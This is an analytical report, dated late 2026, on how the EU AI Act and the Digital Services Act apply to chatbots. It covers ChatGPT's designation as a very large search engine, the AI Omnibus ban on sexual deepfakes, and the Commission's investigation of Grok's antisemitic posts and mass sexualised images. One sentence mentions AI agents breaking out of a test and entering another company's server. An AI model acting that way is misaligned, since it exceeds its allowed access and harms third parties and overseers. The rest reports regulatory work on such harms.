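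The Office could not test every new frontier model thoroughly with that team. It may not have to, because the Act makes the companies responsible for testing and the Office can check their work selectively, much as a tax authority audits only some taxpayers. With contractors, the team could probably investigate one or two models in depth. Handling several urgent cases at once would be much harder, and three developers had incidents in the summer of 2026.

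The UK's AI Security Institute is considerably larger. It had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical, and began with £100 million, according to Transformer. It has no equivalent of the AI Act to enforce, but it had published test results for both Mythos and GPT-5.5 by May 2026, when the EU still had no access to Mythos. Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos so OpenAI rides to the rescue* reported that both models completed a multi-step cyberattack in one of the institute's simulations.

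## Which EU law applies to a chatbot on a large platform?

The AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, can both apply to a chatbot on a large platform. The AI Act regulates the model behind the chatbot, the company that developed it and, to a lesser extent, the chatbot itself, while the DSA regulates the service through which content reaches people, regardless of who made the model. In August 2026 the Commission placed ChatGPT in the DSA's strictest tier as a search engine, and the resulting duties begin by January 2027. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

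### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

Both laws require companies to assess and reduce systemic risks but use the term differently. In the AI Act, these risks come from the capabilities of the most advanced models, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. In the DSA, they come from very large services and their algorithms. In *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission lists the spread of illegal content and negative effects on minors, physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security.

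The DSA requires very large services to look for risks such as a chatbot encouraging a 14-year-old to stop eating. Such encouragement is probably not a systemic risk under the AI Act, because a much weaker model could give the same advice. If a new model can find unknown security flaws in hospital software, its developer must assess that danger under the AI Act even if the model has only a few hundred users, far too few for the DSA's strictest tier.

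Some risks fall under both laws. If a chatbot could manipulate millions of voters, the model's developer would have to consider harmful manipulation, and the service's provider would have to consider the effect on elections.

### How the two laws compare

The DSA's strictest duties apply to services the Commission has designated as very large online platforms or very large online search engines. These services must assess their risks every year, reduce them and pay for an independent audit. They must also give researchers access to data and keep a public archive of the advertisements they show.

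| | AI Act, for models with systemic risk | DSA, for very large services |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers the duties | Placing the model on the EU market, with a presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations | Designation by the Commission, based on at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU |
| Who enforces them | The Commission, through the AI Office | The Commission |
| Since when | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | August 2023 for the first designated services, and four months after notification for later ones |
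| What the company must assess | Dangers from the model's capabilities | Harm from the service's design, algorithms and use |
| Interim measures | Only in the Commission's procedural rules | In the DSA itself |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 6% of worldwide turnover |

A provider with a turnover of €40 billion can be fined up to €1.2 billion under the AI Act's rules on models and up to €2.4 billion under the DSA.

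Interim measures may matter more than the size of the fine when harm is spreading quickly. Under Article 70 of the DSA, the Commission can order a platform to act before a case ends if users face an urgent risk of serious damage and an infringement looks likely at first sight. The Commission's procedural rules give it a similar power over models. A developer could challenge the legal basis of that power, but a platform could not make the same challenge under the DSA.

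The Commission also had much more experience with the DSA than with the AI Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Commission opened a DSA investigation into the social network X over the Grok chatbot in January 2026, seven months before it could enforce the AI Act's rules on models. But the DSA is of little use against agents that break out of a test and enter another company's server, because they aren't spreading content to a platform's users.

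### Is ChatGPT a search engine?

The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites". ChatGPT did not fit this definition when OpenAI launched it in 2022, because it could not access the web, but OpenAI later added a search function. In October 2025 the company reported that this function had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission then began to consider designating ChatGPT under the DSA. According to Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA*, the key question was whether live search was a separate service or part of ChatGPT as a whole.

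Another difficulty was that ChatGPT writes an answer, whereas a traditional search engine returns a list of links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that this should not matter, because the DSA calls for a functional interpretation of "search engine". In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source likewise said that ChatGPT resembles a search engine because it can direct people to a website if they ask. The source said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is. Such a chatbot can come under the DSA through its network, if the Commission has already designated that network.

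The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI had reported an average of about 159.1 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature over the six months to March, according to Search Engine Journal. That is three and a half times the threshold for designation, so the Commission did not need to count people who used ChatGPT only to chat. Roblox, a gaming platform designated the same day, had 46.6 million users, just above the threshold, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

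According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in this tier, which has 28 services. The designation was not a finding that OpenAI had done anything wrong.

The Commission designated ChatGPT by name, not just its search function. It calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it responds to prompts and queries, including by searching the web (Euronews, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). This leaves open how far OpenAI's duties extend to conversations in which ChatGPT does not search.

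*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says the designation decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. It compares the decision to Snapchat's designation, which covered the app's social networking features but not its messaging service. That comparison could help OpenAI, which might argue that a private conversation with a chatbot is more like a message than a search.

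The Commission has a good answer, because Article 34 of the DSA also requires a service to assess its "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may be one. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) similarly considers Grok either part of X or a related system. If someone asks ChatGPT whether two medicines are safe together, it may search the web or answer from its training. A wrong answer could do the same harm either way, so it would be strange if OpenAI had to assess that risk only when ChatGPT had searched.

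From January 2027, OpenAI's risk assessment will probably have to cover how ChatGPT selects and cites its sources. The DSA expressly protects media pluralism, which a chatbot could harm by summarising the news without sending readers to the publisher. Researchers will be able to check for this using the DSA's rules on data access. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is already using those rules to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. OpenAI will also have to assess its advertising system, having announced weeks before the designation that it would extend the system across Europe.

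### What the AI Omnibus changed

The AI Act also has rules for finished AI systems, including a duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. The AI Omnibus settled who enforces these rules on large platforms. Its final text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the AI Office exclusive competence over AI systems that are, or are built into, a designated platform or search engine. The Office is also responsible for most systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, made the underlying model. The Omnibus entered into force in late July 2026, three days after publication, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

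| Chatbot | Who supervises its provider under the AI Act's rules on systems | Do the DSA's strictest duties apply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | AI Office | By January 2027 |
| A chatbot in a designated social network, from the network's own group | AI Office | Yes, through the network |
| A chatbot in a designated social network, from an unrelated start-up | AI Office | Yes, through the network |
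| A model developer's own chatbot with 10 million EU users | AI Office | No |
| A small online shop's chatbot, built by the shop on another company's model | National authority | No |

For ChatGPT the change makes little difference, because OpenAI develops both the model and the chatbot. It matters most for the unrelated start-up, which would otherwise answer to a national authority. But the Office has authority over a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, only if it belongs to the same group as the provider. So although the Omnibus promised simplification, the start-up would answer to the AI Office, while the network would answer to a national authority for its use of the chatbot under the AI Act and to the Commission under the DSA.

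The Office has stronger powers over these systems than over models. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff, with help from the police if the company obstructs them. If national law requires a judge's permission, the Office must apply for it. The Office can also order a company to preserve data, and it can recover the cost of an investigation that finds a breach.

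Periodic penalties can reach 5% of average daily turnover. A company with €40 billion in annual turnover takes in about €110 million a day, so it could owe up to about €5.5 million for each day it refused to comply.

A national authority that suspects a breach by a company the Office supervises can still ask the Office to act. The Office must reply within four months, explaining what it plans to do or why it will do nothing. It must also publish its decisions on breaches, fines and binding commitments.

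The Commission was still preparing procedural rules in October. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft with the same five-year and ten-year time limits on fines as the rules for models. Under the draft, companies would get access to the file only through outside advisers.

### Can both laws apply to the same conduct?

Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, the DSA's risk management rules cover models built into very large platforms and search engines. The AI Act's corresponding duties should therefore "be presumed to be fulfilled", unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

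Once its DSA duties begin, OpenAI could use this presumption to argue that its risk assessment for ChatGPT also satisfies the AI Act. The argument has some force for effects on elections but is much weaker for loss of control or help with biological weapons, which arise from the model's capabilities and may have little to do with how ChatGPT spreads information. The DSA also doesn't require an equivalent of the AI Act's training-data summary. OpenAI sells access to its models outside ChatGPT too, and the presumption applies only "to the extent" that a model is built into the designated service. In any case, the presumption is in a recital, which can't override the Act's articles.

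The Omnibus adds a recital that makes the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation measures and audits the "first point of entry" for examining AI systems on these services. The recital also preserves the AI Office's power to investigate and punish breaches of the AI Act afterwards. The DSA team can ask the Office for its opinion, for example on whether a chatbot breaks one of the AI Act's bans.

The Commission can therefore use both laws against one company, but it has to respect *ne bis in idem*, the principle that nobody should be punished twice for the same thing. Two fines are still possible. In its 2022 judgment in *bpost*, a case about the Belgian postal company, the Court of Justice accepted that two authorities could pursue the same conduct under laws with different aims, provided that the rules made this foreseeable, the authorities coordinated closely, and the combined penalty matched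 the seriousness of the offence. The Omnibus recital similarly provides for regular exchanges of views and proportionate overall fines.

If a social network adds a chatbot without checking its effect on children, and the chatbot's developer, part of the same group, fails to publish a training-data summary, two fines should raise no problem because the failings are different. If the Commission instead fined the group under both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act because the chatbot had manipulated voters, the group would have a much better case against the second fine. For a group with a turnover of €40 billion, the two maximum fines add up to €3.6 billion, but a court would be unlikely to accept both for a single failing.

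The teams also face limits on sharing evidence. According to the recital, the Commission may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The Omnibus article on the Office's new powers is stricter, and allows information collected under those powers to be used only for the purposes of the AI Act. If the DSA team received internal emails showing that a chatbot had no filters, the AI Office might have to request the same emails itself. These limits protect companies from being fined under one law for answers they gave under the other, but they will slow down urgent cases, even though the Commission enforces both laws.

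### The ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material

The AI Omnibus also added two prohibited practices to the AI Act. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

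A provider breaks the ban in either of two situations:

- producing such material is the system's intended purpose, as with "nudification" apps that remove clothes from photographs;
- the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical modification, and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards against this.

The second situation matters most for general chatbots. A provider that lets people edit photographs must expect some of them to ask for nude images of a colleague. It could train the model to refuse, filter requests and results, and block accounts that keep trying. If an ordinary request still works repeatedly and the provider does nothing, it is probably breaking the law. A single failure of a good filter should not count as a breach, because a breach requires the outcome to be reproducible.

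The ban on non-consensual images does not cover all harmful pictures. The recitals exclude cartoonish depictions and realistic images that show no intimate parts or sexual activity, so the ban would usually allow a tool that puts a colleague in a bikini. The ban on use also applies only to deployers, and the AI Act does not count people acting privately as deployers. A teenager who makes a nude image of a classmate at home would therefore fall under criminal law, while the app's provider could be liable under the AI Act.

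National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement. The Office handles systems such as ChatGPT or a chatbot built into a designated social network. A small nudification site built on someone else's open-source model normally falls to a national authority. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says that people and organisations can complain to the competent authority or go directly to court.

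Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. For a company with €40 billion in turnover, that is €2.8 billion, more than the DSA's maximum. A company has some room to dispute the 7% figure. The Omnibus lets the Office impose the Act's normal penalties, including the 7% fine for banned practices, but it also lists a breach of "any applicable provision" among the offences with a 3% maximum. The Commission's higher figure is the better reading, because otherwise the reference to the 7% fine would serve no purpose.

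On the day the ban began, the Commission also sent information requests under the DSA to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked how they assess the risk that nudification apps spread through their services and what they do to stop it. The two laws work well together here because a national authority may struggle to find an app's anonymous owner, but the Commission can put pressure on the app store that distributes it.

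*EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban took effect. One day is too short to judge the ban, but the sites' owners had known since July that it was coming.

Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed new rules when it could have enforced existing ones more vigorously. Her criticism is fair for the largest platforms, which already had to assess the risk of illegal content under the DSA. But the ban also covers a nudification site with 100,000 users, which is too small for the DSA's strictest duties. It also applies to a tool before anyone has shared an image made with it, whereas the DSA mainly covers how services spread such images. Providers will have to wait for detailed advice on which safeguards are adequate, because the Commission's guidelines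 are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

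## Why was Grok investigated under the Digital Services Act?

The Commission opened its case about Grok, xAI's chatbot, in January 2026, when it could enforce the DSA but not yet the AI Act's rules on models. It was also already investigating X, the social network where Grok posts. These two facts explain most of its choice to use the DSA rather than the AI Act. The Commission has not publicly explained this choice and has spoken only of X's duties under the DSA. The case is mainly about sexualised images of real people, including children, that Grok made and posted on X around the turn of the year. It was still open on 6 December 2026.

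xAI bought X in March 2025, so one group now runs the chatbot and the network. Yaşar (2026), in *Digital Services Act as AI governance*, describes the ways people can use Grok: on its own website or app, in a private chat on X, or by tagging its public account, @grok, in a post. The public account caused most of the trouble, because anyone on X can see its replies.

### Antisemitic posts and Holocaust denial in 2025

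In early July 2025, Grok posted praise for Adolf Hitler and claims that Jews secretly control the media. Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, wrote to Virkkunen on 9 July to ask for an investigation (Stieffatre, *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*). Gawkowski thought the posts were no accident, because xAI had instructed the chatbot not to hesitate to make politically incorrect statements. Musk later blamed a technical glitch, according to The National (2025). Neither explanation would excuse X under the DSA, which requires very large platforms to assess risks from both the design and the functioning of their services.

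The Commission began by talking to X, as *EU Commission talking to X about Grok’s antisemitic comments* (Kroet, 2025) reported on 10 July. The following Monday, it called in xAI's representatives for a technical meeting, according to *Musk’s xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok’s ‘horrific’ antisemitic posts* (Kolodny). The AI Act's duties for model providers did not begin until 2 August, so the Commission could not have accused xAI of breaching them in July.

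On 19 September the Commission sent X an information request about Grok under the DSA, with questions about the antisemitic posts. It contacted X again two months later over reports that Grok had denied the use of gas for mass murder in the Holocaust (Newman, *EU looking into X's AI chatbot over 'appalling' Holocaust denial reports*, 2025). Holocaust denial is illegal in France. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said X "has the obligation to take action against risks relating to Grok" (Reuters, *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok*, 2025). xAI answered The National's questions with an email that read "Legacy media lies".

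In early January 2026, the Commission confirmed that it had received answers from X that week to a request about Grok's outputs. CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok* links that request to Holocaust denial, which suggests that the Commission sent a second request in November or later. If X was instead answering the September request, it took more than three months to reply. The Commission has not published the questions or the answers.

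### The sexualised images

On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. In the nine days from that date, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. Many were altered photographs of women whose clothes users had asked Grok to remove. These figures come from *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

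Users mostly did this to other people's pictures. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned @grok for any purpose. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those came from someone other than the original poster. A woman who posted a holiday photograph could therefore find a version that undressed her directly underneath, where her friends and colleagues could see it.

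Several groups tried different ways of counting the images. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of them, one to find women and one to find sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, classified 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Bouchaud used a Google model to describe 20,000 images and checked 100 by hand. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted what the account posted in 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

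| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | 1.8 million of 4.4 million (41%) |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 3 million of 4.6 million (65%) |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% of 20,000 |
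| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |

The first two estimates average about 8,300 and 11,400 images an hour, which is broadly consistent with Oh's count. CCDH's figure is the highest partly because it includes men and children. CCDH also classed images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so its total includes many pictures that are probably legal. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the users' requests and could not determine whether the people shown had consented.

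The estimate for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to an estimate of 23,338. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about age could add further error. Vergnolle writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but CCDH's figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and it uses a wider definition than the legal one. Bouchaud found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire among 20,000, a lower rate than CCDH's, though most of Bouchaud's sample dates from before the surge. Some of the children appeared to be under five.

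All the counts cover X as a whole, and nobody has published a separate figure for EU users or victims. Under the DSA, the Commission needs to show risks in the EU, but it will not have trouble finding victims there. DW's *Can the EU take on Musk over AI 'undressing' feature?* (2026) reports that Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, said on X that Grok had undressed her without her consent.

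### How X responded

X first put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. As criticism grew, X admitted to "lapses in safeguards", Yaşar writes. On 8 January it limited image generation by the @grok account to paying users, and on 14 January it said the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

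These changes had a clear effect on X. The share of @grok's images that showed people in minimal attire fell from about half to less than 10% by 13 and 14 January, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). But the group found that Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images than the version on X. Conger and colleagues found that @grok mostly refused to put women in bikinis but would still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

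The images Grok had already posted took longer to remove. Holyrood reported that 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible on 15 January.

### The order to preserve documents

In early January the European Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. In a social media post announcing the order, the Commission mentioned Grok's "spicy mode", which generated explicit content, and said that some of the output had "childlike images".

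Such an order forbids a company from deleting documents, such as messages in which engineers warned about a feature before its launch, but does not accuse the company of anything. The Commission had used the same power in January 2025 to preserve documents about X's recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which posts people see, after concerns that X was amplifying political content before the German elections. The Commission had not yet opened a formal investigation into the deepfakes when it issued the Grok order.

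### What the Commission is investigating

The Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), they examine whether X complied with its duties to:

- assess and mitigate the systemic risks from Grok's functions on X, including illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to physical and mental well-being;
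- carry out a separate risk assessment, and send it to the Commission, before adding Grok functions with a critical impact on X's risk profile.

The Commission suspects X of breaching Articles 34(1) and (2), 35(1) and 42(2) of the DSA, according to the full press release reproduced by IT-Online. On the same day, the Commission extended its December 2023 case to all the systemic risks of X's recommender systems. X had just announced that it would use Grok to rank posts. PPC Land reports that X published the code for the new system six days before the extension.

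A breach of the second duty may be easier to prove. The Commission has to show only that the new functions were important enough to require an assessment and that X did not send one, whereas proving that X's safeguards were inadequate means arguing about how good they should have been. MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* treats this prior assessment as central to the DSA, which moved beyond the older system of removing illegal content after a complaint.

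heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* reported as a fact that X had carried out no such assessment. The Commission was more cautious, saying that it would investigate whether X had done so and that opening the case did not prejudge the outcome. It did say that the risks "seem to have materialised".

The new investigation covers Grok's deployment "into X", so images that people make privately on Grok's own website are outside it unless they reach X. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, writes that both X and Grok are subject to the DSA, but the Commission had designated only X, and the strictest duties apply to Grok only through X. The announcement did not specifically mention the antisemitic posts as a subject of the investigation, but they could still be covered as illegal content where national law prohibits them.

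The case also does not decide what happens to individual images. Prabhat Agarwal, who heads the Commission's unit for digital services and platforms, told members of the European Parliament at a hearing that the DSA regulates a platform's systems and processes. He said the fastest way to remove a specific illegal image was an order from a national authority, which a platform can carry out within hours (Andrews, *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*).

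### X's risk reports never assessed Grok

Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X has published under the DSA mentions or assesses Grok as a potential risk. One report describes child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but classifies its spread as a "low risk item" on the grounds that X's controls were managing it. The sections on protecting minors mostly discuss how X checks ages and limits children's access to the platform, which does little for a child who does not use X but whose picture somebody else posts there.

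This is the most damaging public evidence against X, with some qualifications. According to the Commission, X has deployed Grok on its platform only since 2024, so the first report may have had nothing to assess. X could also have sent the Commission a separate, confidential assessment of Grok that would not appear in the annual reports. Vergnolle's full study has not yet been published. But Grok had publicly praised Hitler by mid-2025, and it is hard to see how a careful report after that could omit Grok.

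X might argue that Grok is a separate product from another company. That would not help if Grok is part of X or a "related system", as Vergnolle and, more tentatively, Yaşar conclude. The DSA doesn't define a related system, but users can open Grok in a tab on X and post its pictures directly. Musk also said on buying X that the two companies' futures were "intertwined".

Yaşar also identifies X's best counterargument, which is that lawmakers designed the DSA for platforms that carry other people's content, so content generated by a platform's own chatbot fits awkwardly. X could accept that it must limit the spread of illegal images and still deny that the DSA lets the Commission tell xAI how to build a model. However, Article 35 lists testing and adapting algorithmic systems among the measures a platform may have to take. If Grok is a related system, the measures could include changes to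 the model itself.

### Why the Commission used the DSA

The reasons the Commission has given publicly all concern X. The day after the case opened, Virkkunen said that platforms had "very clear obligations" to restrict illegal content, and that Grok was becoming "more and more integrated" into X, so the Commission wanted to see how X was handling the risks (Armangau and Mc Mahon (2026), in *Virkkunen warns X of ‘clear obligations’ amid EU investigation into Grok*). She did not compare the DSA with the AI Act.

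heise online supplied the comparison, inferring that the Commission had no direct leverage over AI systems like Grok because the AI Act was not yet fully in force. For the rules on models this is right, since the AI Office could not compel or fine anyone until August. Timing alone is enough to explain why the Commission did not open an AI Act case in January. It does not explain why no AI Act case followed once the powers began.

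X's status as a designated platform under the Digital Services Act helps to explain the choice, because it meant the Commission did not have to prove that Grok's model belonged to any particular class. The Commission had also been investigating X for two years and knew its systems, its lawyers and its Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which helped to prepare the new case. Moving the case to the AI Act in August would have meant starting again under rules that no one had used, against a different part of the group.

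Agarwal's remarks to the Parliament also suggest a reason for using the Digital Services Act, although he did not present them that way. He said that companies challenge whether the Commission "used the right procedural vehicles" more than whether content is illegal. A regulator that expects such challenges has good reason to prefer a law whose procedure it has already tested.

The DSA also suited the nature of the harm. A law about models could address the making of fake sexual images of real people, but much of the injury came from their appearance in public, under the victim's own post. The Commission also referred to the "dissemination" of illegal content in its announcement. Other tools could undress people in photographs before Grok could, and some were more explicit, but Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive, told the New York Times that none had had Grok's distribution, ease of use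 or integration into a large platform. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such images, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

The Commission's power to impose interim measures is a weaker explanation. The Commission said it might impose them "in the absence of meaningful adjustments to the X service", so the DSA gave it a credible threat that it lacked under the AI Act in January. But it has not announced any, and heise online reported that the Commission saw no need for immediate action because X had repeatedly adjusted its filters. The power may have encouraged X to keep its restrictions, though X had introduced the main ones before the case opened.

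No official is known to have cited the DSA's higher maximum fine as a reason, and in January the Commission could not yet fine model providers under the AI Act. The Commission had fined X €120 million under the DSA in December 2025 for a misleading verification badge, poor advertising transparency and obstacles to researchers. That amount suggests that the maximum is a poor guide to the fines the Commission imposes.

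The Commission did not regard the DSA as a complete answer. Agarwal told the Parliament that an outright EU ban on nudification apps might be a matter for the AI Act. Virkkunen was at first less interested in new rules. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes* reports that she said in a written reply that existing laws, starting with the DSA, were already sufficient to ensure a degree of compliance. Lawmakers nevertheless added the ban that has applied since 2 December 2026.

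### What the AI Act could have added

The AI Act could have covered Grok's own website and app, where AI Forensics found the most explicit images, because a provider's duties apply wherever people use its model. An inquiry under the Act could also have examined more closely how xAI built and tested the model. Vergnolle cites internal documents that describe a Grok safety team of two or three people for most of 2025, and a lawsuit's allegation that xAI trained the model on child sexual abuse material. No court has established that allegation. The AI Office could examine it by requesting records of the training data, which a platform's risk report would not normally contain.

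Because xAI had signed the code's Safety and Security chapter, the Office could have compared the company's safety framework and Model Reports with what Grok did. The Office could also have asked xAI for the results of any tests for sexual images of children that the framework required, or why the framework didn't require them.

Undressing people in photographs may not be a systemic risk under the AI Act, because much weaker tools can do it too. According to Help Net Security, the Commission's list of large-scale harms includes threats to fundamental rights, which supports the argument that the Act covers it. But the scale in this case came mostly from X. A company could reasonably say that it had been preparing for biological weapons and cyberattacks, as the chapter asks, and that its platform was responsible for the rest.

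The duty to report serious incidents is a more promising route because it covers infringements of fundamental rights. X had admitted lapses in the safeguards by 14 January, so under the code's 15-day deadline, xAI's report would have been due on 29 January at the latest. The Commission has not said whether it received one.

xAI would have another defence, based on the date of its model. It released Grok 4 on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the AI Act's duties began, so it could claim the extension to August 2027 for that model and for later versions from the same pre-training run. If the images came from a separate image generator, that model might have used too little computation to count as one with systemic risk. The Office would have had to settle these points before it could even reach the question of safeguards.

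xAI could also defend itself by invoking the AI Act's presumption that a model built into a very large platform meets the Act's risk duties. Yaşar reads this presumption as an attempt to avoid enforcing the same thing twice, but it makes sense only if the platform has assessed the model. X's risk reports do not mention Grok, which could weaken this defence. If X never assessed Grok, the AI Office would have no DSA assessment of it to rely on.

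The AI Act has played no visible part in the case. The Commission has not publicly confirmed that the AI Office has asked xAI about these images, before or after August 2026. The Office may have sent xAI one of that month's information requests, whose recipients the Commission has not named, and it may have raised Grok in its confidential dialogues.

### Did US pressure slow the Commission down?

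The EU came under pressure after the Commission fined X €120 million. The US ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, called the fine "excessive", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio described it as an attack on all American technology platforms, according to PPC Land. The Trump administration also barred five European officials from entering the US, amid accusations that the EU's digital rules amount to censorship. Two days after the fine, X closed the Commission's advertising account, although it said it did so because the Commission had exploited a flaw in X's advertising tool. The US government has since decided to join Musk's attempt to overturn the fine in court (Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

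The effect of US pressure on the Commission is harder to establish. In July 2025, The Irish Times' *Brussels stalls probe into Elon Musk’s X amid US trade talks* (2025) reported that the Commission had held up its older X case while it negotiated over tariffs. Donald Trump had just threatened a 30% tariff from 1 August. The decision had been due before the summer break, according to the Italian news site stol.it, but the EU said the investigation was continuing and had nothing to do with the trade talks. The Commission did not fine X until December.

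The German newspaper Handelsblatt similarly reported that the office of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had delayed opening the Grok case during a tariff dispute with the US over Greenland. DW relayed the report, adding that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had earlier linked lower tariffs to weaker EU technology rules. Greens/EFA's *DSA* (2026), a press release from the Green group in the European Parliament, repeats the claim but cites Handelsblatt, so it is not independent confirmation. Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the Parliament, told DW that there had been "a lot of fear" about Washington's reaction.

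If the report is true, the delay was short. The surge in images began on 31 December and the case opened on 26 January, so the Commission could have lost at most 26 days on that part of the case. But by the time the case opened, the worst was over on X, and the Commission had missed the period in which a threat of interim measures would have protected the most people.

The Commission opened the case despite what AFP, in a report carried by SpaceDaily, calls repeated US threats of retaliation. On the same day, it placed WhatsApp, which is also American-owned, in the DSA's strictest tier. Asked about pressure to roll back the rules, Virkkunen said they were "very important for Europeans". The public record therefore supports the claim that trade disputes affected the timing of some decisions, but not the claim that they stopped the Commission from enforcing the DSA against American companies.

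### The case in December 2026

By 6 December, more than ten months after promising to investigate Grok "as a matter of priority", the Commission had announced no findings. This is not slow by DSA standards. The Commission took two years to reach its first decision against X, and on 3 December 2026 it published preliminary findings against Meta over fraudulent advertisements, in proceedings opened in April 2024 (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). Agarwal had warned in January that he couldn't promise when the Grok case would finish.

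Other cases from 2026 give some idea of what the Commission might decide. It fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million, according to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for CCDH (Sarah K, 2026). Temu had based its risk assessment on general information about online shopping and had not examined its own service. The Commission also preliminarily described Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 as "incomplete and arbitrary". If a vague assessment can lead to a fine, leaving out a major function should be at least as serious, provided the Commission can show that X had to assess it.

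X has shown that it will sometimes cooperate. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported that on 15 July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to correct breaches in the separate DSA case. The Grok case could also end in commitments, such as assessing each new image function before launch. Vergnolle wants it to go further and establish a clear rule that platforms cannot choose which integrated services to leave out of their reports. A formal decision would establish that rule more firmly than a settlement, because X would have to comply or challenge it in court.

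The order to keep documents about Grok expires at the end of December. The Commission does not appear to have announced an extension, so it would have to order one within weeks if it still needed records that X had not handed over.
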